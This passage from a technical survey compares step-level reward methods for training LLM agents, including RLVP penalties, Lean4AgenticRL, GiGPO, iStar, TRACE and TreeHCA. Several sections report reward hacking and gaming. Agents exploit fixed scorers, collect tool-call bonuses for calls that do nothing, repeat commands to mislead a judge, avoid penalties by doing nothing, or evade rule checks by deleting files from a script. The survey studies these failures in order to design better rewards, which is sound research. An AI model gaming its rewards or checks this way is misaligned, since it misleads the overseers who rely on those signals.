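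Correcting the websites mattered even more. As first generated, the shop listed the mouse at $24.99 but showed $34.99 on the product page. The "Add to cart" button changed the page without changing the cart in the database, and no button could set an order's status to "placed", so no agent could have succeeded. Checks and repairs raised the share of possible tasks across all sites from 48.6% to 94.8%. Leaving out the check that each task is possible lowered the agent's success to 38.5%, a larger loss than leaving out the progress reward. *Echoverse TechReport 2* (2026), which describes simulated environments for agents that operate computers, reports that repairing one environment raised the score of the model trained on it from 16.2% to 38.5%.

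### Does recorded progress predict success?

Zhang and colleagues compared their progress score with two alternatives on rollouts from partly trained agents. One was a surface score that rewarded visible activity such as clicks and form edits. The other came from a language model that looked at the pages and judged how much of the task the agent had completed. They used four measures:

| Measure | Meaning |
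|---|---|
| AUROC | The chance that a successful rollout scores higher than a failed one (0.5 is guessing) |
| Spearman correlation | How closely the ranking by score matches the ranking by success |
| Expected calibration error | The average gap between a score and the success rate of rollouts with that score |
| High-progress failure rate | The share of rollouts with a score above 0.8 that failed |

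The state-based score predicted success better than the other two and was better calibrated, with far fewer failures at high scores. The surface score was high for many rollouts in which the agent clicked and typed without meeting the task's conditions. The language model did better than the surface score but overestimated progress when a page looked right and a hidden database field was wrong.

This comparison favours the state-based score because its conditions come from the definition of success. In the mouse task, one of the five conditions is that the order has gone through. A successful rollout therefore scores 1 and a failed one scores less, which makes a high AUROC almost automatic. The effect of the 0.8 threshold also depends on how many conditions a task has. An agent that does everything in the mouse task except place the order scores exactly 0.8 and does not count as a high-progress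 failure, but an agent that meets nine of ten conditions on a longer task scores 0.9 and does count.

The calibration result is harder to explain. Zhang and colleagues write that a progress score of 0.7 corresponds to a success rate of about 70%. But they measured progress at the end of the rollout and describe each condition as necessary, so rollouts that end at 0.7 should never succeed. Perhaps some conditions, such as visiting a particular page, are not necessary. If so, the reward encourages detours. Zhang and colleagues also did not train agents on the surface score or the judge's score, so the comparison shows which signal predicts success but not how much better an agent trained on that signal would be.

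### Penalties for bad moves

In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) argue that environments usually make mistakes easier to check than progress. Li works at Pine AI, whose agent makes phone calls for customers. A program can check whether the agent called outside business hours or skipped a bank's authentication, but it can't easily check whether a conversation is moving towards a refund. Li and Shi therefore keep the outcome reward and penalize the specific action that breaks a rule. They also reward actions that a rule requires.

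Such a penalty is meant to change which policy is best, so it should not cancel out as a shaping reward does. On the airline tasks, for example, a designer could penalise any cancellation made before the agent has looked up the purchase date. The final database check can miss this omission.

To predict when an extra signal can help, Li and Shi look at how much rewards vary within a GRPO group. If the total reward is R = O + βΦ, where O is the outcome, Φ is the extra signal and β is its weight, then:

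Var(R) = Var(O) + β² Var(Φ) + 2β Cov(O, Φ)

When every rollout fails, O is constant and only the middle term remains. Suppose two of four failed rollouts delete a directory they should have kept and get Φ = −1, while the other two get Φ = 0. With β = 0.2, the variance is 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01. Normalisation turns this small difference into advantages of −0.87 for the rollouts that deleted the directory and +0.87 for the other two. The penalty works the same way when every rollout succeeds.

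The formula shows whether GRPO has any difference to learn from, but not whether learning from it is useful. For example, a reward for opening pages also varies between rollouts. In mixed groups, the covariance can remove the outcome signal. Suppose only the two successful rollouts break the rule, and the penalty is as large as the reward for success. The three terms then sum to 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 0. All four rollouts get the same total reward, so the agent learns neither to succeed nor to follow the rule. This is a real risk for the rules Li and Shi have in mind, because they point out that breaking such rules often makes success more likely.

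In their most realistic test, they trained Qwen3-4B on Terminal-Bench and penalised destructive shell commands. The table gives averages and standard deviations over five runs.

| | With penalties | Outcome only |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 9.7% ± 6.0 | 12.2% ± 7.6 |
| Violations per episode | 0.66 ± 0.63 | 3.71 ± 0.52 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 13 | about 4 |

Violations fell by more than 80%, and not because the agent became passive. The difference in completed tasks is well within the variation between runs. But with so few completed tasks, the experiment could hardly have detected a drop in the success rate, and a more capable agent might gain more from a forbidden shortcut. The count also includes only violations the program detects. If the rule checks for deletion commands, it may miss an agent that deletes the same files from a Python script.

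### The inaction trap

An agent can avoid every penalty by doing nothing. Li and Shi showed this with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that proved theorems in Lean, a programming language whose checker verifies each step of a proof. When the only reward was a penalty for steps that caused errors, success fell to almost zero in all three runs. Adding credit for progress fully prevented this in one run, but the other two still collapsed.

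They propose four design rules:

1. Penalise specific actions that a program can recognise, and never a lack of progress. The easiest way to avoid unproductive steps is to take no steps.
2. Keep the outcome reward as the main incentive, and never train on penalties alone.
3. Pair each penalty with credit for the action that the rule requires.
4. Make sure the agent sometimes takes the required action during training, and check it with a program rather than a learned judge.

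The second rule may not be enough when success is rare. If success earns 1 and an attempt succeeds 10% of the time but incurs two penalties of 0.1 on average, its expected reward is 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, which is worse than the 0 for doing nothing. A designer can estimate the success rate and the average number of penalties from a few rollouts before choosing the size of the penalty.

The fourth rule matters most for requirements that an agent is unlikely to discover. In one artificial task, the agent had to read an access file and request permission before writing to a protected file. If it skipped either step, the system reported success but wrote nothing. The agent never read the access file, so credit could not reinforce that step, and every method based only on rewards failed. After a single demonstration, the agent learned to succeed on all the test tasks.

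Li and Shi also compared a programmed rule with a judge that used the same model as the agent. The judge caught every violation, but about 6% of its flags were wrong. Training with the rule ended at 0.38 violations per episode, compared with 0.94 for training with the judge. They describe the rule as decisive in every run, but its average success was 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.47, which is what one fully successful run and two complete failures would give. No run trained with the judge succeeded, so the rule worked better, but it did not work reliably.

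### RLVP's potential does not cancel

Li and Shi also reward progress that a program can verify. In theorem proving, the agent earns a fixed credit whenever the number of unproved goals falls. They call this credit a potential and discuss it alongside shaping rewards that leave the best policy unchanged, but the credit does not meet the cancellation condition.

A potential-based reward would penalize the agent when the number of goals rises, but Li and Shi don't describe such a penalty. An agent that proves "A and B" by splitting it into two goals and proving each gets two credits, while an agent that proves it in a single step gets one. The agent also keeps its credits when the rollout ends, so an unfinished proof can get more credit than a proof that was never started.

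The reward is useful for comparing failures partly because it doesn't fully cancel. If it did, Var(Φ) would be zero and the reward would have no effect in ordinary GRPO.

On algebra theorems, the progress reward did no visible damage. The 4-billion-parameter model reached 90% success after an average of 4.4 training iterations, compared with 7.0 for outcome-only training. At 30 billion parameters, the averages were 5.4 and 8.5, but the 8.5 excludes three of the five outcome-only runs, which broke down. A more conservative optimiser kept outcome-only training stable, but it then took 19.2 iterations to reach 90%. Nearly all the runs that did not break down ended close to 100% success, so the progress reward mainly made learning faster and more reliable.

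The same idea did not work for software repair. Li and Shi examined 48 bugs and considered rewarding the share of previously failing tests that the agent fixed. Two thirds of the bugs had only one such test, so the share was the same as pass or fail. On the others, a 30-billion-parameter model fixed no tests in 156 rollouts. A reward for partial progress gives no signal if the agent never makes any, and a small batch of rollouts can show this before training.

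### Formal checks at three levels

*Lean4AgenticRL* combines progress rewards and penalties for agents that repair software and work on the command line. The agent first explores the task and writes a plan in stages, such as reproducing a bug, fixing it and testing the fix. A second language model translates the plan into Lean, with conditions that must hold before and after each stage, and assigns the agent's later steps to these stages. Training then uses three rewards:

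- **Outcome.** The whole rollout gets +1 if the finished work passes the task's tests and −1 if it fails.
- **Stage.** Each stage gets +1 if its final conditions hold and −1 if they don't. Code checks some conditions, and a language model judges the others.
- **Tool call.** A step gets −1 if a program recognises it as empty activity, and 0 otherwise.

The lowest level exists to protect the middle one. If a stage calls for repeated attempts at a fix, an agent could run the same test several times and mislead the judge. The program therefore flags six kinds of step:

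- a command run for the third time in a row
- a command that does nothing or only waits
- a shell command that prints fixed text
- a script that does the same
- a turn without any action before the end
- a command run again although nothing has changed

This level can only subtract, because an agent could farm a reward for clean steps by taking many harmless ones.

The stage reward has a weight of 0.5 in a successful rollout and 0.2 in a failed one. A flagged step gets −1, or its ordinary reward if that is lower:

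| Rollout and stage | Ordinary step | Flagged step |
|---|---|---|
| Success, conditions met | 1.5 | −1 |
| Success, conditions not met | 0.5 | −1 |
| Failure, conditions met | −0.8 | −1 |
| Failure, conditions not met | −1.2 | −1.2 |

These values apply only when no rollout in the group succeeds or at least 75% do. In other groups, where the outcome already gives a useful signal, every step gets the outcome reward.

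The last two rows show a weakness of the penalty for flagged steps, which has most of its effect in groups that already succeed. Training normalises each step's reward against other steps in the same kind of stage. If every rollout fails and half the steps are in stages that met their conditions, the mean is −1 and the ordinary steps get advantages of about +1 and −1. A flagged step in a stage that met its conditions gets about 0, so training no longer encourages it but doesn't discourage it either. In a stage that did not meet its conditions, the flag makes no difference.

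The tool-call penalty still seems to have worked. After 30 training steps, a 9-billion-parameter model solved 56.0% of the 500 repair tasks in SWE-Bench Verified with the full method and 49.4% without the penalty. The agent trained without the penalty repeated commands 66.8% more often than it had before training, while the agent trained with it almost stopped repeating them. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the change in behaviour is stronger evidence than the 6.6-point difference in solved tasks.

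Lean checks how the conditions fit together, but language models translate the plan, divide the steps into stages and judge many of the conditions, so Lean doesn't guarantee that those parts are correct. In an audit of 1,200 rollouts, Claude Fable 5.1 found errors in 8.0% of the translated conditions, 6.2% of the assignments to stages and 4.8% of the stage rewards. The researchers checked 180 of its verdicts and disagreed with one.

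A plan can also be wrong even if every check is right. In one task, the agent had to write rules that generate legal chess moves. Its plan said that castling requires an empty path and the right to castle, but omitted that a player may not castle out of check. The stage met its conditions, but the program failed two of the four tests because of the omission. Since the agent writes the plan, it also influences the standard for its own stage rewards. Training limits this problem by rewarding the planning phase only for the outcome, so the agent doesn't benefit directly from writing an easier plan.

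### Tool calls that succeed without doing anything

Many environments return a success message after each tool call, and this message is an obvious basis for a reward. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested such a reward in *Screenshots or Tools?* with an 8-billion-parameter agent that could operate desktop programs by clicking or by calling tools. The agent rarely used the tools, so they added a bonus of 0.1 for every call that ran successfully and was not read-only. To stop the agent from collecting bonuses by repeating the same call, they gave the bonus only once per rollout for each combination of tool and arguments.

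They added the bonus after normalisation. If it had been part of the ordinary rollout reward, it would have shrunk to about 0.0001 per step. Added afterwards, it was larger than the usual outcome advantage of about 0.07, so at those steps training rewarded the agent more for calling a tool than for completing the task.

Over 23 training steps, the share of spreadsheet tasks on which the agent used a tool rose from 3% to 33%, but the agent did not get better at unfamiliar tasks. Between 98% and 100% of calls ran without an error, yet none of 23 find-and-replace calls or 16 format conversions did what the task required. The server reported success even when a search pattern matched nothing.

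The one-time limit prevents exact repetition, but an agent could still write 1 into a cell, then 2, then 3, and earn the bonus each time. A better test would check whether the document had changed as requested, but it would not have helped with these two tools because no call would have earned the bonus. Fan, Li and colleagues conclude that the agent needs examples of correct calls, which agrees with Li and Shi's finding that a demonstration can work when there is no successful behavior for rewards to reinforce.

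### What the rules cost and what they miss

Designers can automate much of the work if they also generate the environment. Zhang and colleagues needed 18 minutes to check and repair each website, or about 150 hours for all 500. Their figures for language-model use are inconsistent, since they list 116,400 tokens per website, which would total about 58 million, but report 18 million for all construction work.

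For an existing environment, someone usually has to write the rules. Li and Shi wrote their penalties by hand and call this a limitation. On a set of file-editing tasks, they replaced the handwritten rules with three general ones, based on error codes and on whether a tool reads, changes or checks something, or ends the task. Training was almost as efficient as before. This approach should work best where the order of actions matters, as when an agent should read a file before overwriting it.

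*Lean4AgenticRL* adds computation throughout training because every rollout has its own plan. A full training step uses 1,024 rollouts, and a large language model has to translate and examine each one. Even simple checks can slow training. In Li and Shi's theorem-proving runs, the GPUs were mostly idle while CPUs verified the proofs.

The rules also need testing. According to the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), developers of tool environments often run a known correct sequence of calls and compare the final state with the target. A match shows that the task is possible and that the check accepts at least one solution, but the check might still accept wrong solutions or reject other correct ones.

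Even correct rules may not improve on outcome-only training. Li and Shi tested three sets of rules on airline-service tasks in the style of Tau-Bench. General rules, such as confirming before a risky call, made the agent stop acting within a few iterations. Rules taken from the airline's procedures, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, avoided this problem, as did rules about content, such as never changing a basic-economy ticket. But neither set beat outcome-only training on average. In one comparison over 20 iterations, the average reward rose from 0.09 to 0.50 with the outcome alone and from 0.10 to 0.35 with the content rules.

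Li and Shi explain that such rules can be used to check whether a change is allowed, but not to determine which allowed change the customer wants. An agent that moves a flight to Wednesday when the customer asked for Tuesday may break no rule. A program would need the answer to the task to detect this mistake. The comparison measured only the benchmark's own reward, though, so it would not have shown whether the agent improved at procedures the benchmark does not check.

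### Environments without readable state

An agent's developer cannot access a public website's database. The site also changes over time and may block automated visitors, as Microsoft's *Echoverse* points out, so thousands of attempts at one task would not all face the same conditions. One solution is to train on a copy. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, language models rebuild existing websites as working programs, with a programming interface to their internal data so that code can check the results.

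Developers can also generate new environments with readable state. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes 1,000 environments with their own databases. *AutoWebWorld* (2026) specifies every state of a website and every permitted move between states before a coding agent builds the site, so a program can check each action and detect when the goal is reached. The system produced more than 11,000 verified rollouts on 29 sites, at about $0.04 each.

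A copy of a website has to behave like the original in the ways that matter. In *Echoverse TechReport 2*, training on shallow copies lowered accuracy on live websites from 80% to 75%, while more detailed copies raised it to 85%. Good results on artificial sites also do not guarantee good results elsewhere. One agent completed 58.7% of tasks on Zhang and colleagues' unseen artificial sites but only 18.6% on WebArena.

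Some tasks, such as phoning a bank, have no realistic simulation. Penalties can still work if they depend only on what the agent did. A log shows when the agent called, how often it retried and whether it gave the required identification, without any access to the bank's records. Li and Shi designed their method for such calls but have tested it only on simulated tasks. The log does not show whether the conversation is bringing a refund closer, so rewarding that kind of progress still requires a judge.

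## Can step rewards be learned from outcomes?

Every finished rollout has a result, even if no program can read the environment's state along the way. A designer can use many such results to estimate how much each turn contributed. The step reward then adapts to the environment that produced the rollouts, and nobody has to decide beforehand how much reward a step such as opening a booking should earn. The simplest approach is to train a scorer once on finished rollouts, but Choudhury's experiments showed that an agent can learn to exploit a fixed scorer. Newer methods compare actions taken in the same situation, retrain the scorer along with the agent, measure how much closer each turn brings the agent to a known answer, or return to a turn and try a different action.

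### Comparing actions taken from the same state

GRPO compares whole rollouts. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, add a comparison between single actions. Their method, GiGPO, collects several rollouts of a task, looks for states that occur more than once, and compares what followed each action taken there. The advantage for rollout i at turn t is:

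A(i, t) = O(i) + ω S(i, t)

O is the ordinary GRPO outcome advantage and ω is a weight, usually 1. S is the step advantage, which *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) describes as a normalised return. It is calculated by taking the discounted reward from turn t onwards, subtracting the mean of this quantity across all actions taken from the same state, and dividing by its standard deviation across those actions.

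Suppose a household agent has to chill an apple and put it on a table. In three rollouts, it stands in front of the closed fridge holding the apple. In the first, it opens the fridge and succeeds four turns later. In the second, it washes the apple and succeeds ten turns later. In the third, it walks away and never succeeds. With a reward of 1 for success and a discount of 5% per turn, the returns are 0.81, 0.60 and 0. The step advantages are +0.81 for opening the fridge, +0.30 for washing the apple and −1.12 for walking away.

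This comparison needs no extra rollouts. It can also match two rollouts that reach the fridge by different routes, which the hidden step reward that Sullivan and Koller found in GRPO cannot do.

The step advantage depends on everything that happened after the step, so the third rollout may have failed because of a later mistake. GiGPO can also match steps that aren't comparable, because it groups them by what the agent observes, according to *TAPO* (2026). If the description of the closed fridge doesn't mention whether the apple is already cold, GiGPO compares steps from situations that call for different actions.

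Matches are rare in free text. Two customers can describe the same problem in different words, and a search agent's history contains its own queries and the passages they returned. Even in the text game ALFWorld, *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that 30% to 36% of steps had no match during training. GiGPO can compare an unmatched step only with itself, so the step advantage is zero.

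Their own method, ProxMO, uses degrees of similarity instead of exact matches. It measures how much the wording of two states overlaps, counting rare words more heavily, and calculates an expected return for each step:

B(i, t) = w(i, 1) R(1, t) + w(i, 2) R(2, t) + … + w(i, N) R(N, t)

R(j, t) is the return of rollout j from turn t onwards. Each weight w(i, j) is proportional to exp(similarity / 0.1), and the weights add up to 1. The step advantage is R(i, t) − B(i, t).

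Suppose a step has a return of 0.8. At the same turn, two other rollouts, both failures, were in states with similarities of 0.9 and 0.5 to this step's state. The step's own state also counts, with a similarity of 1. The weights are about 73% for the step itself, 27% for the close match and 0.5% for the distant one. The expected return is 0.58, and the step advantage is +0.22.

Without the close match, the step advantage would be only about +0.005. Fang and colleagues present ProxMO as a solution for unmatched steps, but under their formula a step with no close neighbour still gets almost no credit. The formula also compares only steps with the same step number, so it misses a rollout that reaches the same state one turn later. Two states can also share nearly all their words but differ in the one that matters, such as whether a refund was "approved" or "refused".

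The next table shows the success rates that Fang and colleagues report for Qwen2.5 models, averaged over three training runs. In WebShop, the agent has to find and buy a product that fits an instruction.

| Environment and model size | GRPO | GiGPO | ProxMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5 billion parameters | 70.3% | 85.2% | 90.6% |
| ALFWorld, 7 billion | 79.8% | 89.5% | 94.5% |
| WebShop, 1.5 billion | 52.2% | 62.3% | 67.1% |
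| WebShop, 7 billion | 67.2% | 74.8% | 76.5% |

ProxMO took only about 1% longer to train than GRPO. Its lead over GiGPO is less certain than GiGPO's lead over GRPO. ProxMO also adjusts the outcome advantage for task difficulty, but with the published settings this changes the advantage by at most 2.3%. Yet Fang and colleagues report that removing the adjustment lowered success in every category of ALFWorld task. Such a small change should hardly matter, so chance differences between training runs may explain part of the results.

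### Training a scorer on better and worse rollouts

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, do without matching states. Their method, iStar, trains a second language model as a scorer, normally starting from a copy of the agent. At each training step, the agent attempts some tasks, and an outcome check or a judge sorts the rollouts into better and worse ones. The scorer then learns to make the actions in better rollouts more probable and those in worse rollouts less probable. The reward for an action is:

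r(t) = β log [probability under the scorer / probability under the agent]

The agent's probability comes from the version that produced the rollouts, and β is 0.05. An action that is twice as probable under the scorer as under the agent earns 0.05 × log 2, or about +0.035, and one that is half as probable earns about −0.035. An action includes the agent's written reasoning and its command.

The scorer learns through a multi-turn form of DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse examples. For each pair, the loss is:

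−log σ(sum of r in the better rollout − sum of r in the worse one)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If the better rollout's sum is 0.6 and the other's is −0.4, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is 0.73, so the scorer assigns a 73% probability to the correct ranking.

This loss depends only on the sum of the step rewards, so giving two steps 0.5 and 0.1 fits the data as well as giving them 0.1 and 0.5. The scorer divides the credit based on which actions tend to occur in better rollouts. If successful shopping agents usually begin by restating the request, restating it can earn a reward even if this doesn't help.

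Liu and colleagues normalise the step rewards over all steps in the group and add the result to the outcome advantage with equal weight. A step with a normalised reward of +1.2 in a rollout with an outcome advantage of −0.87 gets a combined advantage of +0.33, so training encourages it even though the rollout failed. They describe this as gating step credit by final success, but a gate would give the step no credit in a failed rollout.

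If every rollout in a group fails, the training signal comes entirely from the scorer, and normalisation magnifies it, as in Wang's experiment with prediction rewards. Those runs collapsed but iStar did not, perhaps because new outcomes keep correcting its scorer.

The table compares success rates with 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, averaged over three training runs. VisualSokoban is the box-pushing puzzle with the board shown as an image.

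| Training | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5% | 14.1% |
| GRPO, outcome only | 80.1% ± 1.7 | 85.6% ± 2.8 |
| RLOO, outcome only | 77.4% ± 1.1 | 86.3% ± 0.6 |
| GiGPO | 84.1% ± 3.9 | 85.9% ± 2.6 |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5% ± 2.8 | 91.7% ± 1.2 |

The two RLOO rows differ only in the step reward, which added 9.1 points on WebShop and 5.4 on VisualSokoban. On WebShop, iStar's lead over GiGPO is within the variation between runs. On VisualSokoban, GiGPO barely improved on GRPO even though positions should recur often on a six-by-six board, so repeated positions don't guarantee better credit assignment.

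In a single run on VisualSokoban, the puzzle's own step penalties raised success from 85.9% to 87.5%, while iStar's learned step rewards raised it to 93.0%. On WebShop, adding the step rewards to the outcome reward before computing advantages gave 81.3%, compared with 89.1% for the full iStar method.

The WebShop scores for iStar (86.5%, from Liu and colleagues) and ProxMO (76.5%, from Fang and colleagues) do not show which method is better, although both papers used the same base model. GRPO scored 80.1% in the iStar paper and 67.2% in the ProxMO paper, a larger gap than either paper found between GRPO and its own method. Liu and colleagues report the best validation score during training, which may explain some of the difference.

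Liu and colleagues also used SOTOPIA, in which two language models play characters with private goals. States rarely repeat in these conversations, so they could not apply GiGPO. GPT-4o rated how well the agent achieved its goal on a scale from 0 to 10. On hard scenarios, training Llama 3.1 8B with iStar instead of GRPO raised its score from 7.92 to 8.06 when it talked to itself, and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. The paper reports these gains as 14% and 48%, but they are 0.14 and 0.48 points, or about 2% and 7% of the GRPO scores. The first gain is about as large as the variation between runs.

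iStar's main drawback is that it needs a second language model, which has to fit in memory and be trained as well. Liu and colleagues report that producing rollouts takes most of the computing time anyway, and that iStar generally did better than the other methods for the same number of GPU hours.

Retraining the scorer keeps it up to date with the agent, but it also changes what the step reward measures with each update, so a rising average step reward does not by itself show that the agent is improving. The scorer learns only from pairs of attempts with different outcomes. If the agent fails every attempt at a kind of task, those attempts provide no such pairs, and the scorer's step rewards for those tasks depend on what it learned from other tasks.

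An earlier version of the paper, *Online Process Reward Leanning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), describes the step rewards as potential-based shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged. But under its own theorem, the sum of the step rewards depends on how good the rollout is, whereas correct shaping rewards add the same total to every rollout of a task. The later version does not repeat the claim in its main text.

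### Measuring how predictable the answer becomes

If a question has a known answer, a useful search should make that answer easier to predict. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, measure this with a frozen copy of the untrained agent. After each tool call, they give the copy everything found so far, followed by the correct answer, and record how probable each token of the answer is. The gap g is the average negative log-probability per token, so a smaller gap means a more predictable answer. The credit for turn k is:

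δ(k) = log [(g before the turn + 0.1) / (g after the turn + 0.1)]

IGPO (Information Gain-based Policy Optimization) is an earlier method based on the same idea. *TreeHCA* (Mukherjee, Carleton and colleagues, 2026) describes it as rewarding the plain reduction in the gap. Zhang defines the reward more generally, as the change in the log-probability of success, which a separate verifier or the language model itself can estimate.

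The table shows both credits for a search that starts with a gap of 3.9. The last column is the average that TRACE uses in training, which includes the next two turns, discounted by 20% per turn.

| Turn | Gap afterwards | IGPO | TRACE, this turn only | TRACE, with the next two turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search finds promising pages | 1.9 | +2.0 | +0.69 | +0.74 |
| Agent opens the page with the answer | 0.4 | +1.5 | +1.39 | +0.39 |
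| Agent repeats the search | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | −0.31 |
| Agent opens a misleading page | 0.9 | −0.5 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

IGPO gives the first search the most credit because it reduced the gap by the largest amount. TRACE rewards the share of the gap that a turn removes, so opening the right page gets more credit. The credits in the fourth column add up to log(4.0 / 1.0), or 1.39. This total depends only on the first and last gaps, so extra searches that find nothing new cannot raise it.

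Looking ahead lets a search share the credit for a page that the agent opens later. But it also spreads blame to turns that did not cause the problem. The last column shows this for the page with the answer and the repeated search. If the repeated search had come just before the right page, it would have earned positive credit. Looking ahead also means that the total no longer depends only on the two ends.

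TRACE multiplies the turn credit by 0.2 and adds it to the outcome advantage. In the last turns, the turn credit also includes a share of the outcome. Unlike iStar, TRACE does not normalise turn credit within the group, so small differences in credit stay small. The log-ratio works like a potential, but the agent keeps the potential's value at the end, so the guarantee for potential-based shaping does not apply. An agent that finds the answer and then reports something else still earns credit for finding it.

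Tao and colleagues trained agents to search a fixed collection of documents, with up to 60 tool calls per question. The table shows average accuracy on four research benchmarks, three of which use the open web.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4% | 16.7% |
| GRPO | 29.5% | 32.5% |
| GSPO, a variant of GRPO | 28.2% | 33.3% |
| GiGPO | 26.5% | 29.7% |
| TRACE | 34.0% | 38.1% |

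GiGPO did worse than GRPO with both models, which fits the expectation that long search histories rarely match. On BrowseComp-Plus, the one benchmark with a fixed document collection, Tao and colleagues also tested variants of the turn credit with the smaller model. GRPO scored 30.0%, rewarding the plain change in log-probability gave 32.4%, and the log-ratio gave 35.5%. This suggests that the log-ratio improves on an IGPO-style reward, although it does not test the complete IGPO method. The longest look-ahead they tried lowered the score to 28.9%, below GRPO. Each ablation is a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

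TRACE needs no additional rollouts, but the frozen model has to read the history after every tool call. Freezing the model keeps the measure from changing as the agent trains. A weak frozen model might miss progress that a better agent could use, but using a checkpoint from step 200 as the frozen model gave nearly the same result as using the initial model (36.1% and 35.6%, respectively).

A page can make the correct answer more probable without supporting it. For example, if the answer is a basketball team, the page might mention the team for an unrelated reason. A search that rules out a tempting wrong answer can be just as useful as one that names the right answer, but may receive a smaller reward. The method also depends on the wording of the reference answer.

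Tao and colleagues limit their claim to tasks with short, known answers. A software bug can have many correct fixes, so the probability of one particular patch may be a poor measure of progress. The airline tasks have a similar problem, because the correct result may be a change in a database or no change.

### Returning to a turn and trying something else

TreeHCA, a method by Mukherjee and colleagues, uses the change in answer probability to decide where the agent should try again. It first collects complete rollouts and flags turns that made the reference answer clearly less probable. It then returns to the point just before a flagged turn, has the agent generate two alternatives to that turn, and continues one of them to the end. The original rollout stays in the data, so the original and new rollouts share a history up to that point and differ afterward.

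One of their examples asks which team Juwan Howard beat to win his first NBA Finals. The agent has found that he won with Miami in 2012 and has retrieved passages that mention several opponents. In one continuation, it answers "San Antonio Spurs" immediately and fails. In the other, it searches for Miami's opponent that year, finds the Oklahoma City Thunder and succeeds. The comparison gives direct evidence that searching again was better than answering.

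TreeHCA chooses between the two alternative turns at random, but favours the one that makes the answer more probable. Without a correction, the earlier turns would look better than they are, because the method selected promising continuations. It therefore gives each continuation a weight of:

w(c) = (1 / ρ(c)) / (sum of 1 / ρ over all continuations from that point)

Here ρ(c) is the average per-token probability of the reference answer after the turn divided by the same average before it. The advantage passed back to earlier turns is the weighted average of the continuations' advantages.

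Suppose the original turn halved the answer's probability and led to failure, with an advantage of −1, while the alternative doubled the probability and led to success, with an advantage of +1. Their ρ values are 0.5 and 2, so their weights are 80% and 20%. Each turn keeps its own advantage, and the shared turns before them get the weighted average, 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.6.

This correction may be too strong. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that inverse weights recover the right average when the method draws every continuation in proportion to its score. They acknowledge that the proof does not cover the complete procedure, which they test with experiments instead. In that procedure, the agent chose the original turn in the ordinary way, before any selection, so giving it four times the weight of the alternative can make the earlier turns look worse than they were.

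In the experiments, the agent answers questions by searching Wikipedia. On multi-hop questions, Qwen3-4B scored 48.5% with TreeHCA, compared with 47.6% for AT²PO, a method that branches where the agent is uncertain, and 46.0% for GRPO. With Qwen3-8B, the figures were 50.3%, 48.4% and 48.0%. Across training runs, TreeHCA's scores had a standard deviation of 0.75 points for the smaller model and 1.27 for the larger one, so its lead over AT²PO is small. The GRPO figures come from an earlier paper.

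Tests on one question set, HotpotQA, separate the effects of branching and credit. A model trained without branches scored 47.5%, one trained with random branching points and TreeHCA's credit rule scored 49.0%, and one trained with the full method scored 51.8%. Each figure comes from one training run, and the full method's HotpotQA score varied by 2.3 points between runs, so the benefit of choosing the branching points carefully is uncertain.

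Mukherjee and colleagues also compared several credit methods on the same model, Qwen2.5-3B. Across seven question sets, GiGPO scored 43.3%, IGPO 43.6% and TreeHCA 44.9%, which is too close to rank the methods with confidence. The experiment also used a simplified TreeHCA. In the algorithm as written, the agent replaces a bad turn during the rollout and follows only the chosen alternative. TreeHCA's gain may therefore come from using the reference answer to collect better rollouts rather than from comparing continuations.

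Training with TreeHCA took 9% to 11% longer than with AT²PO, but AT²PO also branches, so this comparison doesn't measure the extra training time over GRPO. Every new branch requires two alternative turns and one complete continuation. Turns are easy to repeat when the environment is a fixed search index, but a developer would have to restore the files and any programs that were running before branching from the middle of a software repair. TreeHCA also gives different credit to different turns only where a rollout branches, and every turn in a stretch without branches gets the same advantage, as in GRPO.

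### Steps that only accompany success

TreeHCA comes closest to testing a turn's effect, because it restores the same situation and tries a different action. But it uses answer probability to choose where to branch and which alternatives to try, and it usually tries each continuation only once. GiGPO, iStar and TRACE use recorded rollouts without such a test.

More recorded rollouts do not always solve the problem. Suppose a website has two hidden modes, each in use half the time. The agent follows a visual cue that the log does not record, always clicking "confirm" in the first mode and "skip" in the second, and every attempt succeeds. If "confirm" works in both modes and "skip" only in the second, always choosing "confirm" would give a success rate 50 points higher than always choosing "skip". If "skip" works in both modes and "confirm" only in the first, the rate would be 50 points lower.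 The log is the same in both cases, so no method that uses only the log can determine which action deserves credit. Zhang uses an abstract version of this example to prove that even the sign of a turn's credit can be impossible to determine.

Credit estimates that take little compute can still be useful if they usually favour the better action. Zhang recommends checking them on a sample of turns by restoring the situation at each one. For example, a developer could save the environment before 100 turns, replay each turn with several alternative actions, and see how often the learned reward scores the action that leads to more successes higher. Repeating the original action as well would show how much the result varies by chance. This check takes much less compute than branching throughout training, but the agent's behaviour changes, so later stages of training need new samples.

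### When the outcome check is wrong

All of these methods carry errors in the outcome check into the rewards for individual turns. If a reference answer is wrong, TRACE rewards each page that makes the wrong answer more predictable. GiGPO and iStar reinforce whatever tends to come before an outcome wrongly marked as a success.

Learned credit can also turn an omission in the check into an incentive. Suppose the airline agent has found that a booking qualifies for cancellation. In one rollout, it cancels immediately and sends a closing message. In another, it first asks the customer to confirm, as the rules require, then cancels and sends the closing message. Both rollouts pass the database check, so plain GRPO gives them the same reward.

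GiGPO discounts success by 5% for each turn of delay. From the shared state, cancelling immediately has a return of 0.95 and asking first about 0.90. With only these two actions to compare, normalisation turns the small difference into step advantages of +0.71 for cancelling and −0.71 for asking. If every rollout in the group passes, the outcome advantage is zero and nothing offsets the penalty for asking. Removing the discount would remove this penalty.

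## Can the reward for each environment be written or tuned automatically?

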